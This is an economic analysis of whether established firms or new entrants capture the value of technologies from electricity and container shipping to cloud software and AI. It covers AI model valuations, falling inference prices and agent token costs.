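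Some entrants lasted a very long time. General Electric, which listed on the stock market in 1892, made up more than 2 percent of the market's value by 1910 and still did in 2003. General Motors listed in 1917, held between 4 and 6.5 percent for over thirty years, and had fallen to 0.2 percent by 2003. Companies that listed in the 1920s, about thirty years into the electrical era, were worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998. That was almost as much as the companies that listed in the 1970s, although firms invested nearly four times as much in the 1970s.

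Companies that entered in one era became the incumbents of the next. Jovanovic calculates that companies listed before 1935 lost 2.2 percent of their share of the stock market each year until the early 1970s and 3.4 percent a year after 1974. The computer sped up their decline by about half, but even at the faster rate a group's share takes about 20 years to halve, compared with about 31 years at the earlier rate.

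### What share prices leave out

A listing date is a poor guide to a company's age. Procter & Gamble began in 1837 but listed in 1929, so it counts among the successful entrants of the 1920s. Pfizer listed 95 years after it was founded. A spin-off can also make an old business look new. AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies in 1984, and their shares then began to trade separately. They would count as seven entrants unless a researcher traced them back to AT&T.

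Mergers combine the value of old and new companies under one name. Jovanovic and Rousseau list America Online, which began in 1985, as 0.52 percent of stock market value in 2003. By then it had merged with Time Warner, whose cable networks, films and magazines accounted for most of that value. More often an old company buys a young one, and the young firm's invention then adds to the incumbent's value. Jovanovic and Rousseau identified almost 11,000 listed companies that were acquired between 1885 and 2003, so the effect could be large.

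Jovanovic points out that an invention made in a small private firm adds nothing to the stock market's value until the firm goes public or a listed company buys it. Until OpenAI goes public, for example, a stock index includes its value only through the stakes that listed companies such as Microsoft hold in it.

Share prices also move with expectations. Microsoft fell from more than 2.5 percent of the American stock market's value in 1998 to about 1.5 percent two years later, although its products had hardly changed. A rise in market value is also not always a gain. If a new company raises $1 billion by selling shares and puts the money in a bank, the stock market grows by $1 billion but nobody is richer. A measure of value captured should subtract what investors put in, which is why comparing the 1920s with the 1970s is more informative than the total for either decade.

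### The small share that sellers keep

Stock-market studies measure how gains are divided among sellers. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, asked how much sellers gained in total. He counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. He called these Schumpeterian profits, after Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who made innovation central to the theory of growth.

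Suppose an invention lowers the cost of making something from C₀ to C₁, and the innovator keeps a fraction α of the saving. The new price is then

P = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁).

If α is 0.07 and costs fall from 100 to 80, the price falls to 81.40 and the innovator earns 1.40 on each sale. The innovator's advantage then fades, as patents expire and rivals imitate or improve on the invention. Nordhaus assumed that it shrinks by a constant proportion λ each year. If productivity grows steadily at a rate h, extra profit as a share of costs settles at

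α · h / (λ − h).

This allowed him to estimate α from data on the US nonfarm economy from 1948 to 2001. If innovators keep part of their cost savings, profit margins should be wider when productivity is growing faster, and the size of the increase gives α. In eight versions of the calculation, he found values between about 6 and 10 percent, and he took 7 percent as his central figure. With λ at 20 percent, the innovator's share of the saving falls from 7 percent at first to about 2.6 percent after five years and 1 percent after ten.

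An invention keeps benefiting society after the innovator's profit has gone. If it saves $1 a year forever, the saving is worth $10 today at a 10 percent discount rate. The innovator's share starts at 7 cents a year and shrinks by 20 percent a year, so it is worth 0.07 / (0.10 + 0.20), or about 23 cents, which is 2.3 percent of the total. Nordhaus, who also allowed for economic growth, got 2.2 percent, and his estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

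The estimate has several weak points. Nordhaus took the 20 percent rate of erosion from research on how long firms keep paying to renew patents. When he tried to estimate it from his own data, he got negative rates, which make no sense. Booms also raise productivity and profits together for reasons unrelated to invention. His definition of profit excludes investors' ordinary returns and inventors' pay. The estimate is also an average for the whole economy. Nordhaus observes that drug companies seem to keep a large part of the value of new medicines, while farming grew rapidly more productive without making farmers or farm machinery makers especially rich.

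Even if sellers' true share were five times as high, customers would have received nearly nine-tenths of the gains. A claim that incumbents or entrants capture "most" of a technology's value therefore needs to specify whether it means most of the sellers' extra profit or most of the total value to society. Suppose an innovation is worth $1,000 to society and sellers keep $22 of it, with $15 going to incumbents and $7 to entrants. Incumbents have captured most of the extra profit but only 1.5 percent of the total value. If entrants had taken all $22 instead, customers would still have received $978. Nordhaus did not separate old firms from new, so his study doesn't show which of them did better.

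A small share of a very large gain can still make investors rich, but it is easy to overestimate how rich. In an example Nordhaus based on the internet boom, computers, software and communications make up 5 percent of a $10 trillion economy and their productivity grows by 15 percent a year, which creates about $75 billion of new value for society each year. If the firms kept a large part of that value (90 percent in his text, half in a footnote), the value of their shares should rise by about $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise from 1995 to 2000. If they kept 7 percent, the rise should be $410 billion.

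Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, blamed the dot-com bubble on the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold may value the discovery at the current price of gold, forgetting that the price will fall once imitators make gold too.

### Old firms with the right experience

In the stock-market studies, a company counts as an incumbent even if its business has nothing to do with the new technology. Incumbents do much better when their old business resembles the new one. In Klepper and Simons's study, for example, American television firms that had previously made radios outlasted the others. The best-known American television brands of the 1950s, including RCA, Zenith, Philco, Admiral and Motorola, had all sold radios first.

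IBM had a similar advantage in computers. By the early 1930s it held about 85 percent of the market for tabulating machines, which did sums from data punched into cards. The offices that bought these machines would later want computers for the same work. Showalter and Edelson attribute IBM's early lead in electronic computing to its commercial standing in tabulators, although it faced fierce competition from Honeywell, Sperry Rand and General Electric through the 1950s and 1960s.

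Size probably does not explain IBM's success, because General Electric, the greatest entrant of the electrical era, also had the money and engineers to build computers, yet it sold its computer business to Honeywell in 1970. Being first did not guarantee success either. IBM was still mainly a punched-card company when Remington Rand, later part of Sperry Rand, sold the UNIVAC computer that predicted the result of the 1952 presidential election. Remington Rand also made punched-card machines, so related experience was not enough by itself.

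Whether incumbents or new firms gained most from computers depends on the starting date. Jovanovic and Rousseau begin their era in 1971, with the microprocessor, and from then on new firms such as Intel and Microsoft did best. If they had begun in the early 1950s, when firms first bought computers, the main winner of the first twenty years would have been IBM, which had already sold office machines for decades. IBM later lost control of the personal computer, but in a market where many buyers had never dealt with it.

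### The internet

In his comparison of startups with incumbents, Gil guesses that startups took 60 to 70 percent of the value of the first wave of the internet. He counts Google, Amazon, PayPal, eBay, Salesforce, Facebook and Netflix as startups, and Microsoft, Apple, IBM, Oracle and Adobe as incumbents that extended existing businesses onto the internet. He gives no calculation, but the companies he lists make it believable that startups took the larger share. Neither list includes the telephone companies that many people had expected to win.

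The gains took a long time to appear. Nordhaus reports that American producers of computers, electrical equipment and information services together lost $8 billion in 2000, at the peak of the boom, and kept losing money through 2002. At the end of 2003, Amazon made up 0.14 percent of the American stock market and eBay 0.28 percent, and together they were worth about half as much as Coca-Cola. Nine years after Amazon began, the internet's best-known entrants seemed to have captured little value. Amazon is now one of the most valuable companies in the world, while eBay is worth a small fraction as much.

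### Cloud software

The move from software that companies ran on their own machines to software they rent over the internet left better records. In *The Race to Capture Value* (2023), Lauten and George, who work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, followed 262 listed companies that sell software to businesses. They count a company as an incumbent if it listed before Nasdaq technology shares hit bottom after the internet boom, and as a startup if it listed later.

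| | 2003 | Early 2023 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | $99 billion | $323 billion | 46% |
| Startups | $0 | $264 billion | 54% |
| Total revenue | $99 billion | $587 billion | |

Lauten and George report that incumbents kept 55 percent of total revenue, but startups took slightly more than half of the growth. Incumbents more than tripled their sales while losing 45 percent of the market. Their share could only fall from 100 percent, because every company in the 2003 total was an incumbent by definition.

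Startups took a larger share of applications, about half of $231 billion, than of infrastructure, about 40 percent of $356 billion. Lauten and George think applications are easier to replace. Ready-made tools let a newcomer build a modern version of a familiar program, as Salesforce did with customer-management software, and the incumbents were slow to respond. Siebel, the older leader in that market, offered its own online version more than three years after Salesforce. Everything else a company runs depends on its infrastructure, so customers are reluctant to replace it, and established suppliers have longer to adapt.

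The split between incumbents and entrants depends heavily on how Amazon is classified. It is an incumbent by Lauten and George's rule because it listed in 1997, but it was a retailer that had never sold computing to businesses before it launched its cloud service in 2006. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had $173 billion of yearly cloud revenue. Based on the market shares Lauten and George give for the three companies (33, 22 and 10 percent), Amazon's part comes to about $88 billion. If their total for incumbents includes this sum, moving it to the entrants lowers the incumbents' share from 55 to 40 percent. Google counts as a startup because it listed in 2004, though it already had a very profitable search business when it entered the cloud market.

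Acquisitions shift revenue the other way. In 2016 Oracle bought NetSuite, which Lauten and George name among the winning newcomers, so NetSuite's later sales count towards an incumbent. Their sample also omits startups that never went public.

Cloud infrastructure probably earned a larger share of the cloud industry's profit than of its revenue, and the firms that earned that profit were already rich from other markets. Amazon reported an operating profit of $22.8 billion from its cloud business in 2022, while the rest of the company lost more than $10 billion. Many of the younger application companies had spent years selling at a loss to win customers.

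Order of entry may have mattered among the cloud providers. Amazon launched in 2006, Microsoft in 2010 and Google in 2013, and in 2023 Amazon had the largest market share of the three and Google the smallest. But the firms differ in many ways besides timing, and a random ranking of three firms would match their order of entry one time in six.

### Machine learning before 2022

Gil estimates that incumbents took nearly all the value of the AI of the 2010s, while startups took nearly all the value of cryptocurrencies. He says the big uses of image recognition and recommendation systems were Google's and Facebook's advertising, Facebook's news feed, TikTok's choice of videos, Netflix's suggestions and Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Hardly any of the startups that called themselves AI companies did well.

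He offers three possible reasons. The technology may have made products only somewhat better, but a newcomer usually needs a product about ten times better to win. Companies with many users also had the data that the systems learned from, and many startups chose markets where a good product is not enough. In the 1970s, for example, a Stanford program called MYCIN identified infections better than the university's own infectious-disease staff, but hospitals never adopted it.

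The first two reasons fit the theories well. Better ad targeting improved a product in a way that existing customers already valued, and Christensen expected incumbents to win with that kind of innovation. Data and users were complementary assets that a startup could not easily rent.

TikTok's place on the list is questionable. Its owner, ByteDance, began in 2012 and built its business on recommendation from the start, so by Gil's definition it looks like a startup that the wave created. It is now one of the most valuable private companies in the world, and if it is counted as a startup, startups' share is no longer close to zero. The incumbents' gains are also hard to measure. Google's accounts do not separate what machine learning added to advertising from what it would have earned anyway, so Gil's "roughly entirely to incumbents" is a judgement about who used the technology profitably.

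Gil invests in AI companies, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in many more, so both have reasons to describe startups' prospects favorably. Their findings about the past are unfavorable to startups, which makes those findings somewhat more credible, but a poor record also helps an investor who then argues that this time will be different. Readers can check Lauten and George's figures against company accounts, but not Gil's percentages.

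### Which cases to count

Writers on this subject choose technologies that they already know transformed the economy, and they remember each one for its most famous winners. New firms that became giants are easier to remember than old firms that adopted a technology smoothly and earned a little more from it, so a list made from memory will contain too many upheavals. It will also have survivor bias, because failed startups are easy to forget.

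There are also very few cases. Jovanovic notes that 113 years of American share prices cover only two technological revolutions, and so only one transition from an old economy to a new one. American data also leave out countries where the same technologies may have had different winners. The tally depends on how technologies are divided. Computing as a whole is a mixed case, but if mainframes and personal computers are counted separately, each has a clear winner of a different kind. Including container shipping would add a case in which hardly any seller gained much.

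The table below classifies firms by whether they had an established business in any market when the technology arrived. The rows for mainframes and cloud infrastructure are based on reported profits, and the others on share prices, revenue or an investor's judgement.

| Technology | Layer that seems to have earned the most | Leading firms | Old or new | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Electrical equipment | General Electric | New | Share of the stock market |
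| Mainframe computers | Complete machines | IBM | Old, from tabulating machines | Market share and earnings |
| Personal computers | Processors and operating systems | Intel, Microsoft | New | Share of the stock market |
| Internet | Search, shopping and social networks | Google, Amazon, Facebook | New | Gil's estimate |
| Cloud infrastructure | Rented computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Old, from other markets | Revenue, and Amazon's profit |
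| Cloud applications | Business programs | Salesforce and Workday; Microsoft and Oracle | About half and half | Revenue, from Lauten and George |
| Machine learning before 2022 | Advertising and recommendation | Google, Facebook, ByteDance | Mostly old | Gil's judgement |

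## Whether AI starts a new wave of technology or ends an old one

New firms earned the most from electrical equipment, personal computers and the internet, while established firms did better with mainframes and the machine learning of the 2010s. One explanation is that these technologies arrived at different points in longer waves of invention, which favor new firms at the start and established firms near the end. The economist Carlota Perez developed the best-known theory of such waves, and Jerry Neumann used it in 2025 to argue that AI comes at the end of one.

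### Perez's four phases

Perez counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, based on mechanised cotton, steam and railways, steel and electricity, cars and mass production, and, since Intel's 1971 microprocessor, computing and communications. In *Finance and technical change*, Perez (2004) says each takes about half a century to spread. For the first 20 to 30 years, which she calls installation, investors fund new firms and infrastructure until a financial bubble bursts. A recession and tighter regulation usually follow. Over the next 20 to 30 years, which she calls deployment, the rest of the economy learns to use the technology.

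| Phase | What happens | Prospects for new firms |
|---|---|---|
| Irruption | A breakthrough appears while older industries are running out of ways to grow | Good, because established firms hold on to old methods |
| Frenzy | Investors pour money in, until a crash | Money is easy to raise, but many firms fail |
| Synergy | Companies make the technology useful to most people | The survivors become giants |
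| Maturity | Markets fill up and improvement slows | Poor, because the giants absorb new ideas |

Established firms resist a new technology at first because their factories, staff, suppliers and customers are all tied to the old one. Financiers can move their money more easily, although experienced ones may also miss the new technology's potential. The banker J.P. Morgan backed Thomas Edison in 1878 but later turned Henry Ford away, thinking cars were toys for the rich. Pérez (2001), in *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target*, adds that early entry is cheap and the knowledge is often available from universities. Experience can be a handicap, because the new technology needs a different style of management. Later, the leading firms accumulate skills that outsiders can't easily get.

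During deployment, inventions that fit the established technology spread fastest. Once households had electricity and were used to refrigerators, they readily bought freezers and dishwashers. Other inventions take longer to spread. Makers of the first integrated circuits sold them for hearing aids and military equipment, long before computers gave them a mass market.

Perez's theory is imprecise about dates. In a 2003 review of her *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Roehner placed computing in the synergy phase, while Neumann thinks it has reached maturity. Perez says in Lebdioui's *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025) that installation and the turning point after it have lasted longer this time than ever before. She also expects a crash before the golden age. In The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), she told a Financial Times columnist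 that she had never seen a golden age happen without one. Roehner warned that five revolutions are too few to test a theory with more than five adjustable parts.

Perez also disagrees with Neumann about AI's place in the wave. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024), she argues that AI belongs to the computing revolution because it depends on microprocessors and the internet, but she thinks that revolution is only midway through its spread. She compares AI to plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production, and to electricity, which depended on cheap steel. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) suggests instead that AI may be a separate general-purpose technology on a par with steam and electricity.

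These views are compatible, since a general-purpose technology needn't begin a wave of its own. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, yet Perez places it within the age of steel. A technology's place in a wave also doesn't determine who profits from it. Electricity's big winner was an entrant, General Electric, while plastics mainly benefited established chemical companies such as DuPont. If AI also belongs to an existing wave, Perez's theory is consistent with either entrants or incumbents profiting most.

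### Neumann's argument

Neumann's essay for Colossus makes a more definite prediction, in five steps.

1. A new firm needs some years in which large firms don't see its opportunity, so that it can build defences before they arrive.
2. Makers of personal computers had those years, and container shipping companies did not.
3. Large firms recognised AI's promise at once, and outsiders can't experiment freely because large companies own the models.
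4. AI developers will therefore compete their profits away, until only a few survive, funded and owned by the largest technology companies.
5. The gains will go to businesses that use AI to offer more for less, and above all to their customers.

Intel created the microprocessor to avoid designing new chips for every desktop calculator, and hobbyists realised it could run a small computer. Intel listed its 8080 chip at $360 and sold it in bulk for $75. Around 1975 MOS Technology began selling a rival chip for $25, which let Steve Wozniak build the prototype of the first Apple. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and DEC ignored the new machines because their customers weren't asking for them. Neumann searched *The New York Times* for 1976, the year Apple began, and found only four mentions of personal computers. IBM did not enter until August 1981, eight months after Apple raised $100 million by selling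 shares to the public.

### What happened in container shipping

Container shipping began on April 26, 1956, when Malcom McLean, who had run a trucking company, sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker, the Ideal X. Until then dockworkers had loaded most cargo piece by piece, at an estimated cost of $5.83 a ton. Containers cut that to 16 cents, according to INFORMS (2008), a society for operations research. McLean started small to avoid opposition. He bought surplus wartime ships, chose a coastal trade that was already dying, and used Newark rather than Manhattan.

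Once container shipping looked workable, around 1965, every large shipping line entered. Containers still carried less than 1 percent of trade in 1968, but the lines were adding ships so fast that capacity exceeded demand for years. In autumn 1968, a Danish line heard rumours that Japanese companies were about to order container ships, so it arranged a joint service with Norwegian and Swedish lines. A price war cut profits, and the survivors merged or formed cartels.

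McLean sold his company, Sea-Land, to the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in January 1969. Daniel Ludwig, a shipping magnate, had invested $8.5 million at $8.50 a share in 1965 and sold at $50 a share, for $50 million. Neumann found hardly anyone else who got rich from containers themselves. Reynolds was disappointed in its purchase. McLean bought another shipping line in 1978 and had bankrupted it by 1986. Shipbuilders shared in about $10 billion of orders between 1967 and 1972, but demand collapsed after about 1973.

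Cheap shipping suited IKEA well, because the company sold flat-packed furniture at low prices and made its money on volume. It was a provincial Scandinavian company in 1972 and the world's largest furniture retailer by 2008. Walmart used the more predictable deliveries to keep less stock. Other shipping customers lost out. Sears and Woolworth declined, and furniture makers in North Carolina imported cheap pieces from Chinese suppliers until those suppliers replaced them.

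Neumann's account understates how much a patient entrant could earn from container shipping. Gianluigi Aponte founded MSC in 1970, after the first rush, and it made him a billionaire. In 2022 MSC overtook Maersk as the world's largest container line. His example still supports Neumann's warning to investors who buy during a rush, but it contradicts the idea that container shipping never made its owners rich.

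### Whether surprise protects a new firm

The container case also fits badly with Neumann's claim about surprise. The Journal of Commerce's *Container Revolution* reports that the newspaper gave the first voyage three paragraphs and that many companies were slow to adapt. Leigh Bureau's *The Box*, a summary of Marc Levinson's history of the container, describes a "decade of struggle" before wide adoption. Neumann himself writes that most people thought McLean would fail. McLean had about nine years before the large lines arrived. Personal-computer makers had about six years from the first popular kit, the Altair of 1975, to IBM's entry.

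McLean therefore had more time than Apple but gained less from it. Neumann says this was because rivals and regulators moved before McLean could control the ports, sign exclusive contracts or make his own container the standard. The US Maritime Administration began standardising containers in 1958, only two years after the first voyage. Most early makers of personal computers also failed to use their time well, and Neumann says Apple was the only one still competing after IBM entered the market. Microsoft and Intel did better because programs written for their products did not run on others. A quiet start seems to help a firm only if it can use the time to build something rivals cannot copy or rent.

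Large firms knew about language models well before ChatGPT. Google invented the transformer, and Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. They did not expect so many people to want a chatbot, but Google announced its own within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, whereas IBM took six years to respond to the Altair. Neumann is right that OpenAI had very little time in chatbots before large firms noticed. It had longer in selling models to software developers, whom it had charged for GPT-3 since 2020.

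He assumes that large firms hurt newcomers once they notice the opportunity. In AI, large firms have also funded the newcomers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and that Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024. In container shipping, the large lines mostly bought their own ships. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to compete partly because large firms had seen the opportunity and wanted a share of it, so some of the gains go to those firms. Amazon estimated, using its own models, that its stake in Anthropic was worth $60.6 billion by February 2026.

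Claude Code is further evidence that a new entrant does not need to surprise incumbents, because it won customers when GitHub's Copilot was already well established. This does not show that its profits will last, which Neumann doubts.

### Whether outsiders can experiment freely

Neumann says that AI could still begin a new wave if people could experiment cheaply and without permission, as Wozniak did. His test is whether anyone can build and train a language model on a laptop, which is not yet possible. But this test is stricter than the history it is based on, because Wozniak did not make his own microprocessor. He bought one for $25 from a manufacturer and was free to use it as he liked.

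The nearest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model, which outsiders can change and build on without asking. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the closed ones. The largest need expensive hardware, and some licences restrict commercial use, so experimenters have less freedom than Wozniak did. But Neumann's claim that experimenters depend on what the models' owners allow is now largely out of date.

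Free models weaken his third step, because a startup can use them to try an idea that OpenAI or Google would not permit, and strengthen his fourth, because they give every customer an alternative when a closed developer raises its price. If AI did start a new wave this way, the large new fortunes would more likely come from products built on models than from selling the models, just as the personal computer made more money for Microsoft than for MOS Technology.

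### What a high valuation can refute

Neumann advised anyone who did not already own part of a model company not to buy in, but investors who followed that advice have so far missed large gains at Anthropic. The company sold shares in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion and in February 2026 at $380 billion. The second figure included $30 billion of new money, so the existing shares were worth $350 billion, or 1.9 times their September value. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that the company was reportedly seeking by the autumn, each dollar invested in September 2025 would be worth about $7.50, before any dilution from later share issues.

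The price is still consistent with Neumann's forecast, because he expected a few people to make money by selling early. Sea-Land's shares rose almost sixfold in the four years before container lines' profits collapsed. Investors who agree with Neumann about the most likely outcome can also pay a high price. If they see a 70 percent chance that Anthropic will end up worthless and a 30 percent chance that it will be worth $5 trillion, $1.5 trillion is a fair price, ignoring the time value of money.

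Grogan thinks such prices mean even less, because a cloud company that invests in a model developer gets much of the money back as payment for computing, and each valuation becomes the starting point for the next. That is a good reason to distrust prices that suppliers set. But ICONIQ, an investment firm that doesn't sell computing, led Anthropic's September 2025 share sale, so a supplier's interest can't directly explain that price.

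Profits over several years would test the forecast better. A company worth $1.5 trillion at 25 times its earnings makes $60 billion a year. Neumann is wrong if model developers earn sums like that into the 2030s while selling to customers who could choose another supplier. He is right if their prices keep falling towards the cost of computing, even if some shareholders made money by selling at the top.

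### Railways, power companies and telephone networks

Grogan reaches a similar conclusion from older industries. He argues that railways, electric utilities and early telecommunications companies spent enormous sums on infrastructure whose price then fell to that of a commodity, and that the wealth went to those who used it. Andrew Carnegie made steel with the help of the railways, and John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil got special rates from railways desperate for freight. He thinks the same is happening to model developers, because other firms can reproduce their models cheaply and customers can switch models in an afternoon.

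The historical part of the argument is weaker than it sounds. Carnegie and Rockefeller are among the most famous winners of their century, and picking them leaves out the many railway customers who did not get rich and the railway owners who did, such as Cornelius Vanderbilt. Railways and electric utilities also had low margins for different reasons. Railways competing on the same route cut their rates to fill trains, while regulators limited the prices of electric utilities because each was a local monopoly. No regulator sets the price of AI models. Grogan also says that cloud companies keep their customers because moving large amounts of data is slow and expensive, so by his own account, one kind of infrastructure has not become a commodity.

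His main evidence on cost is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model reported to have cost under $6 million to train, about a thousandth of what Anthropic's chief executive had projected for leading models. The comparison exaggerates the difference because DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run of the underlying model, not the research and trial runs before it.

Events since Grogan published the paper in March 2026 have also gone against part of it. He described Meta's commitment to open-weight models as undiminished, a month before Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark. He put Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, or about $750 million a month. In the first half of 2026, its revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month. A commodity seller can grow that fast if demand does, so this doesn't settle the matter, but customers were clearly not leaving closed models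 for free ones.

Whether models become a commodity depends on several things that were not true of rail freight or electric current.

One question is whether the models stay different. A ton of wheat is the same whichever railway carries it, but a better model finishes more of the work. Suppose an open-weight model does a task for $0.30 and gets it right 80 percent of the time, a closed one gets it right 90 percent of the time, and each failure costs $10 of an employee's time. Failures cost $2 a task with the open model and $1 with the closed one, so the closed developer can charge up to $1.30. If the models improve to 98 and 99 percent, the closed one saves only $0.10 a task in failures, so its developer can charge no more than $0.40. A steady lead of three months is therefore valuable only while there is harder work for the next model to do. If AI developers run out of tasks where customers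 notice the difference, Grogan's prediction should come true quickly.

Neumann expects competition to leave only a few model developers, and a few sellers can often keep prices above cost. He also predicts that model companies will take the earnings of any successful application company, by charging it more or by copying its product. They could copy the product even in a fiercely competitive market, but they couldn't charge more, because the application company would switch to another model. No shipping line could take IKEA's profits by charging it more. If Neumann is right that model companies will have this pricing power, he is wrong to expect them to earn as little as container lines did.

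Model developers may also be able to use their own invention better than railways could. The Financial Times column raises the possibility that they will become drug-discovery, healthcare or self-driving car companies. Such a developer would gain as a user of its models, even if their price fell to cost. But it would be an entrant in those industries and would lack the established firms' complementary assets.

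Finally, prices fall to running costs only when someone has capacity to spare. Suppose running a model costs $2 per million tokens, and customers would buy 100 trillion tokens a month at that price or 80 trillion at $3. If developers can together supply 120 trillion, competition between equally good models pushes the price towards $2. If they can supply only 80 trillion, the price settles at $3, because a developer that undercut the others couldn't serve the extra customers. In container shipping, too many ships ruined the lines' profits around 1970, and too few during the pandemic raised freight rates so much that Maersk earned about $29 billion in 2022.

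However, a shortage does not necessarily help a developer that rents its computing, because the cloud company may raise the rent by the same amount.

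## Whether cheaper inference favours startups over firms with large cost bases

Shortages can keep the price of running a model high for a while, but over several years the price depends more on how fast chips and models improve. It has fallen very steeply so far. Many people conclude that this favours startups, which buy AI at today's price and have no older costs, but whether it does depends on which price has fallen and what the older firm's costs consist of.

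### Which prices have fallen

Most estimates of the fall in inference prices track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance. In 2025 Epoch AI picked out each model that cost less per token than every earlier model with at least the same score. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's much smaller Phi 4 scored higher on a test of PhD-level science questions at 12 cents per million. Epoch AI fitted trends to such prices on six tests and found that they fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. It left out reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, because price per token is a poor measure of what their answers cost.

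A newer Epoch AI estimate uses the cost per question, so it can include reasoning models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. The cost fell 7-fold to 10-fold a year for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. An OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 scored 75 percent on the science test for about 30 cents a question, and eighteen months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the prices of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell so fast.

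The cost of inference at a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors arrive.

A cheap model that passes a test may also do worse than an expensive one on other tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that small models trained on the answers of larger ones do unusually well on tests and tend to be more brittle. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and expects the decline could slow because a model below a certain size may never be a capable agent. In one of its examples, reaching about 27 percent on a hard mathematics test took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, but the cost fell only about threefold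 because the newer model cost more per token.

Typical prices have fallen much less than the cheapest ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 list prices to estimate what a given ability costs across all the models on sale. The price per token fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though the true figure could be from 10 to 59 percent, and the price did not fall during 2026. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but had too few models to rule one out. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that prices fell by about 70 percent a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models.

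| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest model at a fixed score, per token | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Rough cost of a fixed ability | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price of a given ability on one marketplace | 70 percent, or 3.3-fold |
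| Zhu | List price of a given ability across the market | 40 percent, or 1.7-fold |

A company that always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets something close to the 13-fold fall, while one that buys a typical model gets a fall closer to Zhu's figure.

The best models can still become more expensive. Finout, which sells software for tracking cloud bills, noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as its Opus 4.8 when it came out in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the later version costs $8 for a million tokens of input and $40 for a million of output. That is a fifth less than Fable 5 but still 60 percent more than Opus 4.8. Newer models also use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that running the leading models on tests costs 3 to 18 times more each year, although any fixed level of performance gets 5 to 10 times cheaper.

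### Why bills rise as tokens get cheaper

If the price of tokens falls 13-fold and a company uses 20 times as many, its bill rises by about half. Agents can easily increase token use that much because they carry out a task in many steps. At each step the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, so the bill grows with the square of the session's length, as Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*.

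If each step of a task adds 2,000 tokens and resends all the earlier ones, a 10-step task sends the model 110,000 tokens in all, and a 100-step task sends 10.1 million. At Fable 5.2's input price, the tasks cost $0.88 and $80.80. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text the model has already processed and stored, which cuts the bills to about $0.18 and $3.58. The longer task still costs 20 times as much for 10 times the steps. These figures exclude the model's answers and the fee for storing text.

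Uber encouraged its engineers to use AI programming tools, ranked teams by how much they used them, and spent its whole 2026 budget for the tools in four months, Fortune (2026) reported in May. About 5,000 engineers had adopted Claude Code faster than the company expected, and heavy users were spending $2,000 a month, according to Orosa in *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over*. Uber's chief operating officer said it was hard to connect the spending to useful features. The company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool, Bloomberg reported in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). In August, Uber's technology chief said the company had also lowered its cost per token, according to Fortune (2026).

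If an Uber engineer uses two AI tools up to the company's limit, the tools cost $36,000 a year. Willison (2026) calculated that this is about 11 percent of the median pay of an American software engineer at Uber, $330,000. If all 5,000 engineers did so, the bill would be $180 million, about 5 percent of Uber's 2025 research and development spending. The same usage by ten engineers at a startup would cost $360,000, which could be a far larger share of the firm's money. Rising bills therefore give startups no general advantage.

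### Chips bought at old prices

People who say large cost bases will make incumbents fail may mean chips and data centres, payroll and older products, or the profit margins shareholders expect. Each affects competition differently, and chips are the easiest to analyse.

Suppose each unit of output from a data centre with old chips costs 2.0 in capital, including a normal return for investors, and 0.8 in running costs such as electricity. New chips bring these down to 0.6 and 0.4. While the price is above 1.0, anyone can make money by building a data centre with new chips, so new data centres push the price down to 1.0.

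| Per unit of output | Old chips | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Running cost | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Full cost | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Left after running costs at a price of 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Loss of capital | 1.8 | 0 |

The incumbent keeps its old data centre open, because closing it would save 0.8 and give up 1.0. It recovers only 0.2 of the 2.0 it invested, a loss of 90 percent. The entrant gets back only its 0.6, so it captures no value. If customers used to pay 2.8, they now pay 1.8 less, and this gain comes entirely from the 1.8 that investors in the old data centre lost.

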